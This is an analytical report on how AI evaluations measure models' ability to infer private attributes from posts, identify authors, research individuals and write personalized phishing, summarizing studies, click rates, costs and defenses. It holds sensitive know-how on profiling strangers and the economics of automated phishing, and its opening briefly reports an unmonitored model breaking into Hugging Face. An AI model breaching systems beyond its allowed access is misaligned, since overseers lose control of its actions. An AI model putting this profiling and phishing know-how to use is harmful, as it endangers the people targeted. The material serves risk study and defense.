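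OpenAI's recent experience is a reason not to rely too much on prior estimates of risk. Before August 2026, OpenAI sensibly concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal use that it considered most dangerous. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

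Together, the arguments for a short list are strong reasons not to subject fraud and privacy invasion to both mandatory safeguards and a halt to development at the highest level, but they are much weaker reasons not to measure these skills at all. Once evaluators have built an automated test, running it on each new model costs little, and a developer could publish the change from one release to the next without promising any particular response. Such a test would not show how much fraud will occur, but a sudden jump in the score would help the company decide what to investigate.

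### What developers test anyway

A skill that is off the list can still come up in a developer's tests, as surveillance does in Anthropic's refusal test. Google DeepMind's capability levels for manipulation concern ability, but manipulation is a different skill from stealing from a chosen victim. Meta defines cyber risk more broadly, which gives it a reason to measure how much a model helps with scams.

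OpenAI says it still studies its models' persuasive abilities outside the Preparedness Framework, but it sets no capability threshold for this work. The definition of harmful manipulation in its legal framework is broad enough to include a scam, though the examples concern elections and public opinion.

OpenAI's document also touches on fraud in its definition of loss of control, which includes any autonomous conduct by a model that would be extortion or theft if a human did it. Theft by a model acting on its own would therefore fall under a listed risk, but theft by a person using the same model would not, even though the model would need much the same skill in both cases.

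## Measuring how well models infer private facts from text

Dangerous-capability tests leave out attribute inference, which means guessing personal facts from ordinary posts, but researchers have had an automated test for it since 2023. On that test, the best models are nearly as accurate as careful human readers, at a small fraction of the cost. The accuracy figures are easy to misread.

Suppose someone posts on a public forum, "Still thirty Year 9 books to mark before half-term, and the tram was late again." The comment doesn't name a job, country or city, but someone with Year 9 books to mark is almost certainly a secondary school teacher. "Year 9" and "half-term" together suggest England or Wales, where few cities have trams. A model can make the same guesses in seconds and narrow them down using the writer's other comments.

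A model can also expose private facts it memorized in training. If its training text included a phone number, it may repeat the number when a user supplies the words that came before it. Most privacy research on language models concerns memorization, and *Position* (2025) puts indirect attribute inference at only 5.8% of published work. Memorization threatens people whose details are in the training data, and a developer can reduce it by cleaning that data. Inference works even on a comment written this morning, because the model needs only general knowledge about things like schools and trams, which cleaning doesn't remove. Models can also infer where a photograph was taken.

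### The founding study

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first comprehensive test in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 520 randomly chosen public profiles from Reddit, a discussion site where most people post under invented usernames. The profiles contained 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, posted in 381 forums where people were likely to mention personal details.

Nobody had asked these 520 people about themselves, so two of the researchers read their profiles and recorded whichever of eight facts they could deduce: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They rated from 1 to 5 how certain they were of each answer and how hard it was to find. They could see which forum a comment came from, and they could use a search engine for the hardest cases. The work took 112 hours and produced 1,184 labels. The main test used the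 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3. The researchers did not hire outside labelers or publish the profiles, because the data was personal.

Nine models then read the same comments without the forum names and gave three guesses for each fact, with the most likely first. Top-1 accuracy is the share of facts for which the first guess is right, and top-3 accuracy is the share for which any of the three is right. A guess of an exact age counted as correct if it was within five years of the label. For places and jobs, a program compared the wording of the guess and the label, GPT-4 judged the unclear cases, and a person checked whatever still did not match.

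GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% top-1 and 95.2% top-3 accuracy. Larger models generally did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66%. GPT-4's top-1 accuracy varied considerably between attributes.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4, top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
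| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Sex makes up more than a quarter of the labels and is the easiest attribute to infer, so it raises overall accuracy. Without it, GPT-4's accuracy is about 81%. The income figure rests on only 40 labels, so each label changes it by 2.5 percentage points. Top-3 accuracy is a generous measure for attributes with few options. Sex had two options and relationship status had four, so three different random guesses would always include the correct sex and would include the correct relationship status 75% of the time.

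The human answers are the answer key, so people score 100% by definition. How often they agree with each other is a better basis for comparing them with GPT-4. The researchers labeled about a quarter of the data twice, and where both labelers were at least fairly certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 facts, or 90%. GPT-4 agreed with the labels only slightly less often, although it could not see the forum names or search the web. On the 222 facts the labelers agreed on, its first guess was right 92.7% of the time.

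GPT-4 processed all 520 profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or roughly four cents each. At $20 an hour, the human labelers' work would have cost about $2,250. Staab and colleagues conclude that the model was about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. The speed figure compares the hours of people working on one profile at a time with the time GPT-4 took running eight requests in parallel, and the labelers also spent time on ratings that an attacker would not need. Even if the true ratios were several times smaller, one person could afford to profile thousands of strangers.

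### Anonymized text, refusals and chatbots that ask questions

A forum could strip identifying details from comments before publishing them. Staab and colleagues tested this with a commercial Microsoft tool that replaces names, places, organizations, dates, ages and numbers with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high given that the tool had removed every place name it recognized. The tool worked best where people had stated a fact almost openly. Across the five attributes tested this way, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest cases, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest. In the invented comment, such a tool might delete the "thirty" and the "9" but leave the marking, the half-term and the tram.

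Developers could instead train their models to refuse, but in 2023 they had hardly begun. Meta's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments about distressing subjects such as domestic violence, so a safety filter unrelated to privacy may have caused them. It is hard to train models to refuse these requests because the requests resemble ordinary reading comprehension.

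A chatbot can also draw private facts out of people through conversation. To avoid experimenting on real users, Staab and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4 chat with another that played an invented person. The first copy tried to learn the person's location, age and sex without making its purpose obvious, and the second was instructed not to reveal them. In 224 conversations with 20 invented people, the first copy's top guess was right 60.3% of the time for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex. The location score is the most striking because there are so many possible cities, while the score for sex is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

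Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, later ran a randomized trial with 502 people. Each person talked to one of twelve chatbots, made by combining three openly available models with four sets of instructions. One set was ordinary, and the other three told the chatbot to collect personal information. More than 90% of the people who talked to a chatbot with those instructions disclosed some, compared with 24% of those who saw a form asking for such details.

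The more direct chatbots collected the most, but people found them intrusive and more often gave them false answers. A sympathetic chatbot collected less than these but still far more than the ordinary one, and people trusted the two about equally. Software counted the facts that people typed, so the trial measured disclosure and did not test what a model could infer beyond those facts. The participants were experienced survey takers talking to a university's chatbot, so they may have been more open than people would be with an unknown service.

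### Synthetic people

Because nobody could responsibly publish the Reddit profiles, other researchers couldn't check the results on the same data or compare defenses fairly. Staab and colleagues released 525 synthetic examples, but each was a single question and answer, which is not how people write in a forum.

Members of the same group then built a replacement called SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024). They used GPT-4 to invent 300 people, each with a writing style and values for the same eight attributes. AI agents playing these people wrote 7,823 comments in 103 discussion threads. A human reviewed every comment for facts that a reader could infer, and the researchers kept the 1,110 labels that matched the invented person's details. When 40 volunteers tried to tell the comments from real ones, they were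 right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

Yukhymenko and colleagues tested 18 models on the new data. GPT-4 again scored highest, at 76%. Scores were about ten points lower than on the real profiles, but the models ranked in much the same order. One reason for the drop is that real people sometimes state their age or home town, which the researchers had told the agents not to do.

Synthetic data exposes no real person, and the true answers are known. But the comments are written by a model, so a model asked to infer facts about the writer may do well because it has learned the same stereotypes, such as how a taxi driver talks. The models rank in the same order on real and synthetic data, which is reassuring but does not show that their scores would be similar on both.

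### Newer models and longer histories

The 2023 study used a few pages of text per person, but many people have posted far more. Du, Li and colleagues (*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, 2025) built AutoProfiler, in which several AI agents read a user's posts in small batches and correct a profile of the user as they go. They compared it on SynthPAI with the older method of putting all the text into one request.

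| Attribute | GPT-4, one request | GPT-5, one request | GPT-5, AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 69.4% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Education | 73.0% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 66.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |
| Location | 80.0% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Occupation | 73.9% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Place of birth | 88.0% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 79.2% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Sex | 92.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

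Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 added less than five points on any attribute, while using the agents added up to 19, so elicitation mattered more here than the choice of model. With GPT-4, AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and 59 cents per Twitter profile, compared with about an hour for a person. Du and colleagues also ran it on 250 active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each. It produced 86 different facts per user, and more than half were sensitive, such as facts about health or family.

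A later comparison casts doubt on the advantage of the agents. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on the older GPT-4o and found almost no difference on SynthPAI, where a single request scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%. They then tested the methods on 93,591 real comments by 208 Reddit users, taking each person's age and sex from the tags users attach to their own names. The single request got 92.1% of these facts right. AutoProfiler got 57.0%, largely because it failed to finish for 64 users, most of whom had very long histories. Even for the 143 people on whom every method finished, AutoProfiler scored 82.2% and the single request 94.8%. The researchers' own system, a third method, also scored lower than the single request, so the result did not serve their interests.

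The system traces each guess to the posts behind it, typically about 3% of what a user had written. From those posts alone, a model still got 51.9% of the facts right, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. Much of the revealing information is therefore in a small part of a user's history, so editing or deleting a few old posts can remove much of it.

People also reveal personal information in conversations with chatbots. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored the accuracy of what GPT-5.2 produced about users from such conversations. High scores were less common for family composition and current residence than for most other attributes.

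### Naming the author of a single text

Both GPT-5 and GPT-4o are more than a year old. Evidence on current models comes from a related task, naming the author of a text instead of guessing facts about them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one text at a time, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, all posted after its training data ended.

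This skill combines memory with inference. The text is new to the model, but the author's other writing was probably in its training data, so the model can recognize a style or a set of interests. Desai and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they asked each model to rate how familiar it was with each person's name. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as well known, 20% of those by moderately familiar writers, and none of the 91 by unknown writers. More reasoning helped most with partly familiar people. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest.

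A model is therefore unlikely to name someone this way if they have posted little online, though it can still infer their job or city from a single comment. Deleting posts doesn't protect people who have posted a lot, because existing models have already learned from those posts. Refusals offer little protection either, since they were still rare in late 2026.

### Rewriting as a defense

If removing names is not enough, a model can rewrite the revealing passages. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), one model picked out the words that did most to reveal a fact. A second model explained step by step how it would infer the fact, then rewrote the revealing parts. On SynthPAI, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.6% to 33.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 67.5% to 34.7%, so the models still inferred about a third of the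 facts correctly. Desai and colleagues found that AI rewriting also only partly hides an author's identity.

Yan and colleagues also added a short string to the end of a text to make models refuse to analyze it. Together with rewriting, this reduced the accuracy of several openly available models from around 50% to below 5%. But finding such a string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which the researchers did not have for GPT-4o or Gemini. An attacker who noticed the string could delete it. An attacker who guessed at random after each refusal would still be right about 13% to 16% of the time, so the figures below 5% overstate the protection.

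These defenses also depend on people noticing that a text is revealing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short SynthPAI texts, each of which allowed a model to infer one of the eight attributes, and asked which attributes a model could infer. On average, participants recognized the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They recognized location and relationship status over 60% of the time, but occupation only 21% of the time.

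The participants then tried to rewrite each text so that a model could no longer infer the fact. They succeeded in 28% of cases, while ChatGPT, given a simple instruction, succeeded in 50%. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective approach. Making a detail more general or leaving it vague worked about two-thirds of the time or better. In the invented comment, "the tram ran late once more" would reveal as much as the original, but "getting home took ages" would remove the clue to the city. The participants knew the survey was about privacy, so people typing an ordinary message are probably worse at spotting what it reveals.

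### Common errors in reading the scores

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a simple guess would be right. GPT-4 correctly inferred the sex of 90.2% of 1,900 Twitter users, half of them women, which is a strong result because a random guess would be right half the time. Staab and colleagues note that the best specialized program in a 2018 competition on similar data scored 82.2%. For age, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that guessing the median age for everyone in SynthPAI is right to within five years for 24.0% of them, and GPT-4's 69.4% is nearly three times that.

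Ignoring the baseline can also make a good defense look bad. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, rewriting the text reduced a Llama 2 model's accuracy on location from 74% to 7%, but on sex only from 79% to 53%. Since a coin toss would get sex right about 50% of the time, rewriting had still removed most of what the text revealed about it.

Scoring rules matter as much as baselines. Two teams gave GPT-4o the SynthPAI comments in a single request. Yan and colleagues report 70.6% accuracy, and Khan and colleagues report 88.7%. Khan and colleagues used a filtered set of 700 facts and accepted coarser answers, such as the right region instead of the right city. The 18-point gap is larger than most gaps between a model and its successor, so scores from different papers are poor evidence of progress.

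The labels can also be wrong. SynthPAI's profiles describe invented people whose details are known, and when Yukhymenko and colleagues checked human labels against those details, they matched only 83% of the time. The people who labeled the real profiles had more information and dropped their least certain answers, so they may have made fewer mistakes. Still, the 85.5% accuracy on those profiles measures agreement with two careful readers. If a reader and a model both assume that a commenter on car repair is a man, the model's answer counts as correct even if the commenter is a woman.

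The AutoProfiler study had a similar problem. The researchers checked 1,000 of the system's guesses about Reddit users by reading the posts, and judged every high-confidence guess correct. On Twitter, they chose public figures and academics so they could compare the guesses with outside knowledge or public pages, and the same model was right 86% to 90% of the time.

The 2023 test also scored only facts that the labelers thought they could infer. They labeled 1,066 of a possible 4,160 facts (eight for each of 520 people), or about a quarter. The 85.5% score is therefore not the chance that a model can infer a given fact about a random Reddit user. A model might have little evidence for the other three-quarters, and the test does not show how often it would guess wrongly.

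Finally, a model may have seen the test during training. To check for this, Staab and colleagues gave most of the models the first part of 720 longer comments and asked for the rest. The models reproduced little beyond well-known jokes, web links and similar common text. This check detects only word-for-word memory, and the results of Desai and colleagues suggest that a current model may recognize an active user without such memory. SynthPAI and its answers have been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on them. Du and colleagues give a similar warning about GPT-5 and their own data. Testers can reduce the problem by using private text or text written after a model's training ended, as Desai and colleagues did.

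### Rare attributes and wrong guesses

The standard tests cover attributes that everyone has, such as age and place of birth, but none covers an attribute that few people share. The most serious misuse of attribute inference, finding the members of a persecuted minority, depends on that kind of attribute.

Suppose that 1% of a forum's users belong to a small religious group, and that a model can detect members from their posts. Its sensitivity, the share of members it correctly flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-members it correctly leaves alone, is 95%. In a forum of 10,000 people, there are 100 members and the model flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 others, which is 495 people. The share of flagged people who really are members is

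90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%

So about 85% of the model's positive guesses are wrong, although it classifies about 95% of the 10,000 users correctly. A program that flagged nobody would classify about 99% of them correctly and find no members, so overall accuracy is not a useful measure for rare attributes. For half of its positive guesses to be right, the model would need a specificity of about 99.1%. The share of correct positive guesses also depends heavily on how common members are in the group. If one user in five were a member, 82% of the same model's positive guesses would be right.

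A test for this danger would have to include many people without the attribute and report sensitivity and specificity separately. The studies of the eight common attributes report neither figure for a rare attribute, so their accuracy results can't show how well a model would do at searching for people who have one.

The low share of correct guesses does little to protect the members. Someone using the list to harass or arrest people would still reach 90 of the 100 members, along with 495 people outside the group. An employer or landlord who quietly rejects everyone on it would harm more than five outsiders for each member. People on the list may never learn that it exists, so they can't correct it, and those who find out may have no way to prove they don't hold a belief.

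A wrong guess can also look convincing. AutoProfiler gave its highest confidence rating to 83% of its guesses about Reddit users, and most of these systems give reasons for their answers. Wrong guesses about who wrote a text carry the same danger. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence, it named the wrong person about 13% of the time. Someone wrongly named as the author of a harsh anonymous review could lose a colleague's goodwill or a job.

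## Measuring automated research on individuals and personalized phishing

Attribute inference starts with text that somebody already has. A fraudster who has only a name or an email address must first find out who the person is, then write something that the person will act on. Researchers measure these two abilities separately. They measure the first, reconnaissance, by how accurate the finished profile is and how much time and money it took. The second is spear-phishing, which means sending a deceptive message written for one particular person to make them click, pay or reveal something. Researchers usually measure it by the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link, compared with the rate for an ordinary scam email.

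A model can be good at researching individuals and bad at writing phishing emails, or the reverse. It may build an accurate profile of someone and then write a clumsy email, and one well-chosen email can work on a whole university department without any research on its members.

### Consent and deception

A test of attribute inference needs only text, but a realistic test of phishing has to deceive people, because participants who know that an email is fake will not treat it as they would a real one. The research stage is also a problem because the tool collects facts that people did not offer and may name their colleagues. Even simple simulations can cause trouble. In the study *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. It canceled another, which impersonated the chief executive, because of the confusion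 it caused.

One solution is to recruit volunteers and hide part of the purpose from them. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, told volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails but did not mention phishing or click tracking. An ethics board approved the deception, every link led to a harmless survey, and the researchers explained everything afterwards.

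Researchers can also test personalized phishing as part of an employer's security training. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) did this at a German university for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. The training was compulsory and the researchers did not ask for individual consent, but the university's administration, its data protection office and an elected staff council approved the study. The council insisted on anonymous click data so that nobody could punish an employee for clicking. As a result, employees could not withdraw later, because the researchers could not tell whose data to delete.

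The most cautious option is to tell participants everything and ask what they would do. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written and real phishing emails, because live tests on targeted individuals raise ethical concerns. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) used a survey because a live trial would have sent messages about real coworkers and projects into real workplaces. Such surveys protect people well, but they record opinions rather than behavior.

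Heiding's and Czybik's teams both withheld the code of their tools, which makes misuse harder but also stops other researchers from repeating the trials exactly.

### How accurate the profiles are

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers on and around university campuses and university email groups, offering a $5 gift card or donation. At sign-up, participants gave their affiliation and main field of work. For those assigned to receive AI-written emails, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web, usually read two to five sources, and wrote a profile of each person's work, interests and colleagues. The models never refused to do this research.

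The researchers themselves graded the profiles, rating 88% as correct and sufficient, 8% as describing the right person with limited information, and 4% as describing the wrong person.

These are good results, but the participants had made the task easier by giving their affiliation and field, which let the tool identify the right person even when the name was common. People at universities also often have public pages about their work. The tool wrote profiles only for the two groups that received AI-written emails, so the 88% comes from at most 51 people. The researchers graded each profile as a whole, so a profile with nine correct facts and one false one might get the top grade. The study does not show what share of the facts was correct or useful.

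The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), compares the 88% profile score with a figure of 25% for 2023, but the 25% is the share of that year's AI-written emails that needed no changes. The paper's table has no profile score for 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how much reconnaissance improved. The share of emails that needed no changes rose to 71% in 2024, so the writing improved a great deal.

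Czybik and colleagues gave their tool only an email address for each of the university's 7,741 employees, and 4,010 of the addresses (51.8%) led to any public information. The tool used small models that anyone can download and run. The researchers noticed that it sometimes mixed up people with similar names, but they did not grade the profiles for accuracy. A score based only on people with a public presence would therefore overstate how much of a workforce an attacker could research this way.

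Automation saves a lot of time. Two of Heiding's researchers built four profiles by hand, spending an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds on each, plus another 10 minutes and 10 seconds writing an email from it. The automated tool did both for about four cents. Czybik's system needed about 45 seconds of computing and three cents per person.

All these figures come from GPT-4o or weaker models. Current models can work on their own for much longer, so the scores are probably low estimates of what an attacker could get today.

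### Click rates in the trial of 101 volunteers

Heiding and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive one of four types of email. The control group received a real spam email, with its text toned down until mail programs accepted it. A second group received an email that human experts had written using established advice on persuasion. A third group received emails that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from each recipient's profile without human help. A fourth group also received Claude's emails, but two of the researchers first checked each profile and email and could correct them.

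The paper gives percentages. The table adds the counts that fit them and 95% intervals calculated with the journal version's method.

| Type of email | People | Clicked | Click rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26 | 3 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Fully automated | 26 | 14 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Automated with human checks | 25 | 14 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

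One passage in the journal version reverses the sizes of the two automated groups, which makes no difference to the conclusions.

The ranges are wide because the groups are small. For a rate of 54% among 25 people, a simple estimate of the uncertainty is

1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 25) = 0.195

or about 20 percentage points either way. The fully automated emails beat the control by 42 points, with an uncertainty of about 23, so chance is a poor explanation for that gap. The difference between the fully automated emails and the experts' is close to zero, with an uncertainty of about 28 points. Claude could really be much worse than the experts, or much better. To detect a true difference of ten points reliably, a trial would need about 390 people in each group.

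The tie also depends on the experts' method. They sent their whole group one email inviting students from any field to apply for research positions, without researching each person. So the trial compared individually researched AI emails with a good mass email. The researchers say a mass email suited their volunteers but would probably work badly on a larger and more varied audience.

A formatting mistake also makes the experts' 54% click rate an uncertain standard for judging the model. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended over the rest of the message, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Of the 13 who received the email as intended, five (38%) clicked. These numbers are too small to show that the mistake raised the click rate.

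The unpersonalized control email advertised a $320 workshop, while the experts' email offered research positions, so some of the gap may reflect the better offer. But participants' explanations suggest that personal details also mattered. About 40% of people in each AI group said that personalization made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. The sender's address was the most common reason for suspicion.

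*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) describes an earlier trial by several of the same researchers. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, 37% of recipients clicked on emails by GPT-4 and 74% on emails that people wrote with an expert method. In the later trial, the experts' rate was 20 points lower and the models' rate was 17 points higher, so more than half of the gap closed because the experts did worse. The participants and emails also differed, so the two trials are weak evidence that models caught up with experts within about a year.

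### Why a tie with experts matters

Suppose that the tie is real. A fraudster who can already write like an expert would gain no extra clicks from the model, only time. The economic model by Heiding and colleagues shows how much that time could be worth. It assumes that a successful attack earns $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. An email with a 54% click rate then brings in, on average,

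$136 × 0.54 × 0.0235 = $1.73

whoever wrote it. The researchers count 30 minutes of human work for an expert's email and one minute for an automated one. The takings per hour of work are therefore about $3.50 for the expert and $104 with automation. At average US wages, only the second is worth doing.

This comparison favors automation too much in one respect. The researchers count half an hour for each expert email, but the experts in the trial wrote a single email for their whole group of 24 people, which is just over a minute per person. Half an hour would be a fair estimate for an individually researched email, but the trial never measured the click rate of such emails when experts wrote them.

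The 2.35% also comes from ordinary online marketing, because the researchers found no credible figure for phishing. At their lowest assumption, 0.6%, someone who could earn an average US wage would lose money even with full automation. Including a one-time cost of about $16,000 to build the tool, the researchers estimate that an attacker in a low-wage country would need between about 2,800 and 46,000 targets to break even, depending on the share of clicks that pay.

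Human checking added little to the click rate. The researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails, mostly by a word or two, and corrected 8% of the profiles. They report an average of 2 minutes and 41 seconds per email, which is 92% less than doing everything by hand. Their economic table uses 4 minutes and 24 seconds, which would be about 87% less.

AI-written emails were known to be cheap before anyone had measured their effect. According to Czybik and colleagues, Julian Hazell used models in 2023 to write personalized emails for more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, based on Wikipedia pages, for a few cents each. Hazell sent none of them, so the work did not test whether anyone would click.

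### A field trial on 7,741 university employees

Czybik and colleagues tested the idea on a large staff who had not volunteered. A week before the first emails, all employees received notice of a phishing exercise, without exact dates. The researchers then sent four kinds of email over two weeks.

The researchers sent automated personalized emails to 3,310 people, and 10.0% of them clicked. Recipients clicked in 3.7% of the delivered generic emails with model-written text and 4.1% of those with human-written text. The highest rate was 24.2%, for personalized emails by a human security researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 people.

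The paper's main claim is that personalization by models increased the click rate by a factor of 2.74. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the researchers work, gives a factor of 2.4. Both figures overstate the effect because they compare different kinds of employees. Only employees with public information about them could receive a personalized email, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any.

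The fairer comparison is with generic emails that the researchers sent to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have public information. Of the 547 that arrived, 32 (5.9%) drew a click. Among automated personalized emails that arrived, the rate was 10.4%; the 10.0% figure also counts emails that never arrived. Personalization therefore raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8, which is still a large effect for three cents an email.

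More information about a person did not make the automated emails work better. The table groups employees by profile length and combines the two kinds of generic email.

| Public information | Automated personalized emails | Generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% of 1,073 | 5.5% of 183 |
| Medium | 12.1% of 1,062 | 6.6% of 181 |
| Most | 6.3% of 1,042 | 5.5% of 183 |

For people with the most public information, personalization made almost no difference. Czybik and colleagues compared the texts and found that emails based on long profiles kept fewer of the profile's details and strayed further from its topics. The recipients may also have been different, such as busier or more used to strangers writing to them. A better model might use long profiles better, so this weakness may not last.

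Both the human and the software differed from those in Heiding's trial, which may explain why the human did more than twice as well as the software this time instead of tying with it. The human researched every target individually, which Heiding's experts did not. The software was weaker because Czybik and colleagues modeled an attacker who avoids commercial AI services for secrecy, and they used no model larger than 14 billion parameters. When they tried ChatGPT with a few consenting people, it wrote better profiles. The 24.2% is also uncertain by about eight points either way, and it depends on the skill of one person.

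Automated phishing can cost less per click even when a human's emails are clearly more effective. If the human's time costs $20 an hour, seven minutes per person cost $2.33, and at a click rate of 24.2% each click costs almost $10. Each click on the automated emails cost about 30 cents. The human also needed nearly 12 hours for 100 people, while the software produced emails for all 4,010 in about two days on one graphics processor.

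### Text messages and workplace details

Studies that ask people how they would respond to a message allow closer comparisons than live trials, because each participant can judge many messages. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) was a pilot study of text messages with 25 people, who supplied personal details knowing that the researchers would use them to write messages. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages, and students working under a time limit wrote the rest.

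Each participant ranked 12 messages from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would click. They said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students', a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students were beginners, so the study does not compare the model with a skilled fraudster. Participants did no better than chance at guessing which messages a model had written.

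Francia and colleagues ran a survey for *Engineered Persuasion* to find out how much personal detail helps phishing emails. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States, who described their jobs, a coworker and a shared project. GPT-4o wrote eight emails for each participant at four levels of detail, from only the workplace's name to the coworker and the project. The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing.

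Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of answers at the lowest level and 43.0% at the highest. The two middle levels, both at about 36%, were not clearly different from the lowest. Among answers in which participants would not click, the share reporting the email fell from 37% to 28%.

In 220 of their 329 comments about personal details, they said that the details made a message more convincing, and in the other 109 that they made it less so, mostly because something was wrong or vague. For example, a teacher-like task that was not part of someone's job, or a department that did not exist, revealed that the email was fake. A false fact in a profile can therefore hurt an attacker more than a missing one, which is another reason to grade the facts one by one.

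### Older adults

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with two Reuters journalists to test AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers recruited through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to join a behavioral study about emails, and each received one to three emails. Anyone who clicked went straight to a page explaining the study.

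Twelve people each clicked on one of the 268 emails. That is 11% of the volunteers, plus or minus about six percentage points, and 4.5% of the emails. One of the 12, a retired doctor aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam before his bank stopped the payment.

The trial had no control group and no emails written by humans, so it cannot show whether AI made the emails more effective. The emails were also standard texts sent to many people, without research on each recipient. The gap between the 11% in this trial and the 54% in the student trial therefore doesn't measure how careful older people are.

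The 91 emails written by Meta's models drew eight of the 12 clicks, while the 33 written by OpenAI's models drew none. Twelve clicks are weak evidence of which model deceives best. Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 people who clicked as "compromised", but they had only opened a link.

### What click rates leave out

People who sign up for a study about emails expect unusual ones. Heiding and Lermen think this made their volunteers more careful, especially as several messages came within a few days. But people who have been promised targeted emails may also open a strange one more readily, because they assume it belongs to the study. The measured click rate could therefore be much too high or much too low. The rate at the German university was probably too low, because staff had regular phishing training and a recent warning, and Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who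 got no warning clicked more often.

Some participants may never have seen the message. In the trial of 101 volunteers, only 60 claimed their gift within a week or clicked on a link, so the click rate among people who read the email could be higher than 54%. Recalculating the rate from the 60 alone would overstate it, because that group includes everyone who clicked but may omit some people who read the email without clicking.

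Clicking a link also doesn't mean losing money, since someone may open it out of curiosity and close the page when it asks for a password. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) went beyond counting clicks in a trial with about 9,000 employees of a US university, sending questionnaires to 34 people who had entered data. Even people who enter data may not lose money, because a second login check or a bank may still stop the thief. Click rates therefore don't measure how much these skills add to the fraud that criminals actually commit.

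The trial also differed from real attacks in its handling of mail filters. Czybik and colleagues had the university's filter let every message through, so that the trial would measure people and not software. When they did run their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged only one of 3,949. A large real campaign would probably leave other traces besides its wording. The researchers point out that an attentive security team would have spotted their own campaign because it reused the same sender names.

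All of these studies tested single emails or text messages, not phone calls or long conversations. Heiding and Lermen warn that models can keep up a believable exchange for days or weeks to gain a victim's trust before asking for money, but their trial did not test this. A click rate for one email is weak evidence of that skill, because a model that writes an excellent first message could contradict itself by the tenth, and one that writes a dull first message could still be very patient afterwards.

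### Detecting the messages with models

Models can also flag suspicious emails. Heiding and colleagues gave 381 emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each one was to be suspicious, and counted a score of 50 or more as a detection.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, from the trial | 51 | 100% | 15% |
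| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Ordinary phishing from databases and inboxes | 53 | 81% | 69% |
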